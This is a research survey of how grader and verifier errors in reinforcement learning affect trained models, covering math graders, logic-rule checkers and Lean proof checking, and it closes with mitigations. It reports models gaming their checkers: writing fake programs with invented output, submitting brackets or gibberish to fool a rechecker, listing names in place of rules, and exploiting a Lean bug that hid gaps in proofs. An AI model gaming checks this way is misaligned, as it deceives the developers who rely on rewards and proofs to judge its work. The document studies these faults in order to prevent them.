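GRPO's formula uses the grader's verdict without checking whether the answer is correct. It therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors.

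### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

A grader makes a false rejection when it marks a correct answer wrong, for example 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, and a false acceptance when it marks a wrong answer correct.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured both errors in four graders for mathematics. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was a mistake. The table counts only the kinds of rewriting that each grader is claimed to handle.

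| Grader | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Text, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX formulas | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on about half of the answers, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in its LaTeX setting. The SymPy-based grader never rejected a correct answer that it could parse, but it failed to parse one in eight. A training program that gives unparsed answers a reward of 0 treats them as wrong, which is the same mistake as treating a solver's "unknown" as "no".

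The SymPy-based grader also accepted wrong answers, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000, but rejects 8,052 when the reference is 8,051, because the difference is about 1.2 parts in 10,000. In Xin's test, it accepted every off-by-one answer it could read when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

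Models don't produce these rewritings at the same rates, so Xin's figures don't show how far off any benchmark score is. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based graders on answers that models had written, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were right, but the graders rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems. They rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

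According to *TinyV* (2025), the main cause of false rejections is ordinary words in the model's answer or in the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that the same study examined about 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. This figure is a share of the rejected answers, while the 14% is a share of the correct ones, so the two aren't comparable.

Benchmark scores depend on these details too. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which changing how the final answer was extracted shifted scores on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Comparing two models' scores therefore means little unless both were marked by the same grader with the same settings.

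### What the errors do to a trained model

If a grader makes its errors at random, training can tolerate many of them. Let r be the share of correct answers that it rejects and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

1 − r − a.

With r = 0.14 and a = 0.01, the difference is 0.85, and training still favors correct answers, but less strongly. If both rates are 0.5, the difference is 0 and the model has nothing to learn from.

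Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model reached 72.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the formula predicts slower learning at worst.

Real graders' errors follow patterns, which a model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals and built particular faults into an otherwise perfect grader. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and went on to learn the arithmetic.

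False acceptances did more damage. Models trained with a grader that accepted near misses stopped improving because almost every answer earned the reward. Another grader accepted anything that contained the word "python", and a model trained with it learned to write what looked like a program, followed by a made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for that model, compared with 85.6% for one trained with the perfect grader.

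The grader's initial error rate didn't predict these results. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept near misses only on one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse. The one-sided rule apparently trained them to give answers that were too high or too low.

Reducing false rejections can introduce false acceptances. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that the rule-based grader rejected, and this raised the average score of the model being trained from 55.0 to 57.3 on six benchmarks. They then fine-tuned the rechecking model, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 rounds of training with the fine-tuned rechecking model, rewards rose sharply while the real quality of the answers fell. The model being trained had learned to submit a single bracket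 or a long stretch of gibberish, which the rechecking model often accepted.

### Why training finds rare faults

If a fault made a checker accept a wrong answer in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary attempts, a test with 3,000 ordinary attempts would miss it 97% of the time, and most users would never encounter it.

If 1 in 100,000 training attempts triggers the fault, a million attempts would trigger it about ten times. A million attempts take about 122 rounds at 8,192 per round, as in DeepSeek's training. Each time an attempt triggers the fault, training makes the model more likely to repeat that attempt. If the share of such attempts doubled every ten rounds (an invented figure), it would reach about 1% after 100 rounds and about two-thirds after 160.

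A bug rate from ordinary use therefore understates the risk under training. The rate applies to a fixed kind of question, while training keeps shifting the model's attempts toward whatever earns more reward. Ordinary users were unlikely to run into the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but the same can't be assumed of a training run with direct access to the kernel.

Faulty problems add to the pressure to exploit bugs. If a formal statement is false, no valid proof exists, so an attempt that triggers a bug may be the only one of the 32 to earn a reward, and it then gets the maximum advantage of 5.6. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants and found 398 defects that a machine could prove, including false statements and statements with contradictory premises.

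Some faults don't spread during training. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with many different trigger phrases, the less common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers became rarer, even though the grader rewarded them. But all the phrases they chose appeared in 5–15% of the model's answers before training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a fault that initially affects 1 in 100,000 answers.

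Gupta and Joshi describe another harmless case, in which incomplete tests of computer programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on better tests. False acceptances didn't increase over 800 training steps. The survey concludes that the harm depends less on how often a grader makes mistakes than on whether the model can learn to reproduce those mistakes.

### Models that satisfied the checker without doing the task

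In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker ran the rule and confirmed that it gave every train the right direction.

Some models listed the eastbound trains by name. Such a list passes the check, but it doesn't explain what makes a train eastbound and can't be used to classify a new one. In one case, GPT-5's answer looked like a rule but was still a list, because it named individual cars instead of describing them. To detect these answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and ran the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails.

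Across all the models, the researchers counted 40 such shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting and 84 at its highest. Models without this kind of training, such as GPT-4o, produced none.

Those comparisons can't prove that the training was responsible, because the models differ in other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model, one with the original checker and one with the checker that renames the objects. Only the first copy learned the shortcut, which shows that the weak original checker was the cause, though the experiment covered a single type of puzzle.

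In the best-known case in Lean, at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs relied on a bug in the part of Lean that processes what people type (Rute, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*). The model had learned a combination of commands that left a gap in the proof and suppressed the usual warning. Lean reported no error, but it never stored the theorem or sent the proof to the kernel. Nobody in the discussion knew whether anyone had noticed the bug before.

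Listing the axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. Replaying the stored proofs with lean4checker would not have exposed it, because no proof had been stored. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

In another Zulip Chat Archive thread, Thomas Zhu suggested that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 might also have learned in training to exploit misformalized problems. He pointed to a benchmark problem with a faulty formal version, which the model had "proved" by deriving a contradiction. One example can't establish that the model learned this in training, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when general-purpose models wrote the translation and proof together.

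*ProofGate*, a later audit by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, suggests that faulty formal statements are a much more common problem than bypassing the kernel. The audit checked 635 published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, another trained model. None had gaps, though 11 relied on native evaluation. But an automatic comparison flagged 15.2% of the formal statements in DeepSeek's test set as different from the original problems. The audit covered only published proofs, so it doesn't show what the checker accepted during training.

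De Moura writes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut" and calls the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety. The word "every" overstates the evidence, since some of the faults in Egashira's experiments died out. The claim is still a sensible assumption for checker designers, because nobody can predict which faults a model will learn to use.

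### Reducing the risk

The first precaution is to set the formal statement before the model starts, as Comparator requires. That statement may be wrong, so the builder should also check the training problems for false statements and contradictory premises.

The checker that gives the reward should be as strict as is practical. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest available verification during training. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which gets its rewards from a Lean server, also argues for auditing proofs at the kernel level. Strict checking slows training, but a builder can limit the delay by running a fast check on every attempt and the strict one only on attempts that pass.

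A model can learn to satisfy any checker that affects its reward, so it helps to keep a second, stricter checker out of training and use it only to measure progress. Huang and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o mark answers to 1,000 training questions at regular intervals. The gap between GPT-4o's marks and the fine-tuned grader's rewards grew, which showed that the model was fooling the fine-tuned grader.

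A held-out checker can't reveal a fault that it shares with the training checker. A second proof kernel, for example, will also accept a valid proof of a statement that was formalized incorrectly. The held-out checker also loses some of its independence if the builder keeps choosing whichever version of the model scores best on it.

Using an accurate grader for only part of training may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues used their perfect grader in one of every ten steps, which mostly prevented the models from getting stuck at a mediocre level. They had to use it in every second step to prevent the collapse with the "python" fault. In most cases, the model still produced the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

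The remaining precaution is to audit a sample of the rewarded answers by some other means, such as an expert's reading. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training records can't replace such audits. If the grader gives the same verdicts whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, training produces the same records in both cases, so no analysis of those records can tell the cases apart.

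The researchers also tested audits on a small model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. The audits in this experiment were always right, but an expert reading long proofs may make mistakes.

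Audits are more likely to catch a fault once answers that exploit it have begun to spread than when it first appears. If 1% of the rewarded answers exploit a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the share is 1 in 100,000, the chance is only 0.3%. A builder therefore has to repeat the audits throughout training, and should also audit suspicious-looking answers, such as a very short proof of a problem the model had never solved before.
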